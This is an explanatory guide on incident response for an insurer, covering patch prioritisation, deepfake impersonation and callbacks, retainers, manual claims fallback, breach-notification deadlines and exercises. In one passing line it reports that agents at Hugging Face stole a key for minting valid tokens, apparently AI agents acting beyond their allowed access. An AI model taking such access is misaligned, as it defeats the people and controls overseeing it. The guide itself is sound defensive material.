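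As a third option, the insurer can sometimes disconnect the vulnerable system from the internet until the test is finished, much as European governments did with their websites. If several servers do the same job, the insurer can patch one and watch it for an hour before patching the rest.

The plan doesn't have to treat every flaw as an emergency. VulnCheck knew of real attacks on only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws, or about 1.4%. Others may have been exploited without anyone noticing, so known attacks help decide which flaws to handle first but don't justify ignoring the rest. The ranking should also use the data map, because a flaw matters more on a server that can open the data lake than on one that can't.

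The plan also needs to give staff time to fix flaws. In Team8's 2025 survey, conducted before the number of flaws rose, more than 40% of security chiefs said that over 40% of their critical flaws were past the deadline for repair, mostly for lack of staff or time. Observer recommends that a named senior leader approve the order of repairs, so that a junior engineer doesn't have to choose between a security patch and a project that another manager wants finished.

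### Checking who is really asking

Response plans rely on people recognising each other, and AI has made that reliance easier to exploit. Boston Consulting Group describes an engineering company that lost $25 million after a video call with a fake version of its chief financial officer.

A callback still works against a cloned voice, but only if the employee uses a number that didn't come from the caller. SC Media points out a similar weakness in requiring two people to approve a payment, since the second approval adds very little if both have watched the same fake video call. The second person should check the request through another channel, such as a payment system that requires a physical security key.

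The insurer should apply this rule to payments, changes of bank details, password resets for administrators and new access rights. Suppose someone who sounds like the owner of a garage phones to change the bank account into which the insurer pays for repairs. The handler should call the number in the signed contract rather than the one in the case record, which a thief with a handler's password might have changed. A colleague should also confirm the new account with the garage in writing.

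An incident response gives attackers a good opportunity to impersonate staff, because people expect urgent and unusual orders during an attack. A caller using a clone of the incident commander's voice could tell an engineer to unblock an account. A login doesn't prove who is giving the order either if the attacker has stolen a key for making valid tokens, as the agents at Hugging Face did. The response team needs phones and a chat service that don't depend on the company's logins, and a printed list of phone numbers. Any order to restore access or delete logs should require a callback, even if that causes a delay of a few minutes. The team can follow an order to disconnect something immediately, because disconnecting is usually easy to reverse.

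### Reserving help and working without the system

The insurer can't count on hiring investigators during a surge. Sygnia turned companies away during one. The usual solution is a retainer, a contract that reserves a response firm's help in advance.

An insurer with an incident response firm on retainer may still have to wait for help. Suppose the firm has 20 response teams and 200 customers on retainer, and ten customers need help in a normal month. If that number triples, 30 customers will need 20 teams. The contract should therefore state how soon work must begin and what happens if every team is busy. A second firm in another region might help, although the October surge affected companies in several parts of the world. The insurer's staff should also know how to isolate systems, copy evidence and search the logs, so that they can manage the first two or three days alone.

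During that time, the insurer may have to work without its claims database. A tested fallback also speeds up the response, because a manager will shut down a system more readily if doing so doesn't stop every payment. If handlers normally process 3,000 claims a day but could do 600 by hand, the plan should state which claims come first, such as those from people who live on weekly injury payments or have lost their homes in a fire.

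To pay them, the handlers need names, sums and bank details they can read without the network. The insurer could save an encrypted list of these every week and keep it offline. Because the list is another copy of sensitive data, it should leave out the medical letters and appear on the data map with an owner and a deletion date. When the database is back, somebody has to enter the manual payments before the normal payment run, or the insurer will pay some people twice.

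### Notification deadlines

Breach notification laws give a company a fixed time to report an incident. These are some of the main ones in the EU and the US:

| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Learning of a breach | 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Learning of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report a month after that |
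| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software | Learning of an exploited flaw or a severe incident | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rules (US) | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days |
| HIPAA (US) | Health insurers and most healthcare providers | Discovering a breach of health records | No more than 60 days to tell the people affected |

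An insurer in the EU generally follows DORA, a law on digital resilience in finance, instead of the reporting rules in NIS2. Under DORA, the company must send a first report within four hours of classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. US states have their own laws, and since January 2026 California has required companies to tell its residents about a breach within 30 days.

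Some of these rules are new or may change. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, ahead of most of its other requirements. NIS2 works through national laws, which differ in detail. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. A plan built around 72 hours would meet either limit. In the US, a 2022 law called CIRCIA requires critical infrastructure companies to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once the final rule from the cyber agency CISA is in force. The insurer's lawyers should recheck every deadline at least twice a year.

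Each law requires the insurer to know what the attacker reached:

- Under the GDPR, the report should give the rough number of people and records and the kinds of data involved. The insurer must also tell the people themselves if the risk to them is high, and doesn't have to tell the regulator if a risk is unlikely.
- Under NIS2, an incident can be significant because of the harm it does to other people, so stolen medical letters may count where stolen test data would not.
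- The Cyber Resilience Act covers incidents that weaken a product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions. The insurer is more likely to receive such a warning from a supplier than to send one, and then has to find out which of its data that product handles.
- For US investors, whether an incident is material may depend on whether the thief took 40 claims or 260,000.
- HIPAA and the state laws depend on whose records the thief took and what was in them.

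Suppose the insurer learns at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a thief has used the shared account from the blast radius calculation. The GDPR deadline is 6 p.m. on Monday, since the weekend counts. On Friday night, the insurer knows only that the account has access to 260,000 claims. By Sunday, it has learned from the access logs that the thief opened 3,100 of them. The insurer can report that figure on Monday, add details later, and start contacting the people whose records are most sensitive.

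The logs are useful only if the attacker hasn't altered them. The Legal 500 alert warns of new evidence that AI-assisted intruders can tamper with forensic records, which makes it harder to establish what they took. The insurer should send its logs to separate storage that the shared account can't change. Software can draft the notices, but Megas and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which ones need a person's approval before they are sent, particularly those with legal consequences.

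### Sharing what the insurer learns

Companies can also report an attack voluntarily to help others. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist of what to report, such as the information the victim lost, the approximate number of users affected, and the external systems the AI model could access directly. A company with a good data map could provide all three fairly quickly. The checklist also covers the text of any malicious prompt and the model's response, which other companies could use to test their own assistants.

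CISA encourages partners to share reports early, even if they are incomplete. A voluntary report doesn't replace a mandatory one. The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects shared technical warning signs from public records requests and from use in regulatory enforcement. The law doesn't protect everything a victim might send, so the insurer should remove claimants' details first. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and later revived it temporarily, so the lawyers should check that it is in force.

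### Practising against the clock

CISA has run two discussion exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other governments. The insurer can run a smaller one that tests its timing. SC Media suggests starting some exercises after a safeguard has failed, for instance when two people have approved a fraudulent payment and the log looks normal.

The insurer could begin an exercise with an alert at 11 p.m. on a Saturday that a processing worker is reading files from the data lake. The head of claims doesn't answer, and the response firm says it can't start until Tuesday. Ten minutes later, a caller who sounds exactly like the chief executive tells the engineer to reconnect the worker because an important customer is waiting.

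An observer records when the engineer isolates the worker, whether anyone calls the chief executive back, and who takes over from the head of claims. The lawyers then have until the end of the exercise to draft a GDPR notice from the logs and the data map. If isolating the worker took 70 minutes and the attacker needed 45, the insurer has to save at least 25 minutes, and the observer's notes show where the delays occurred.
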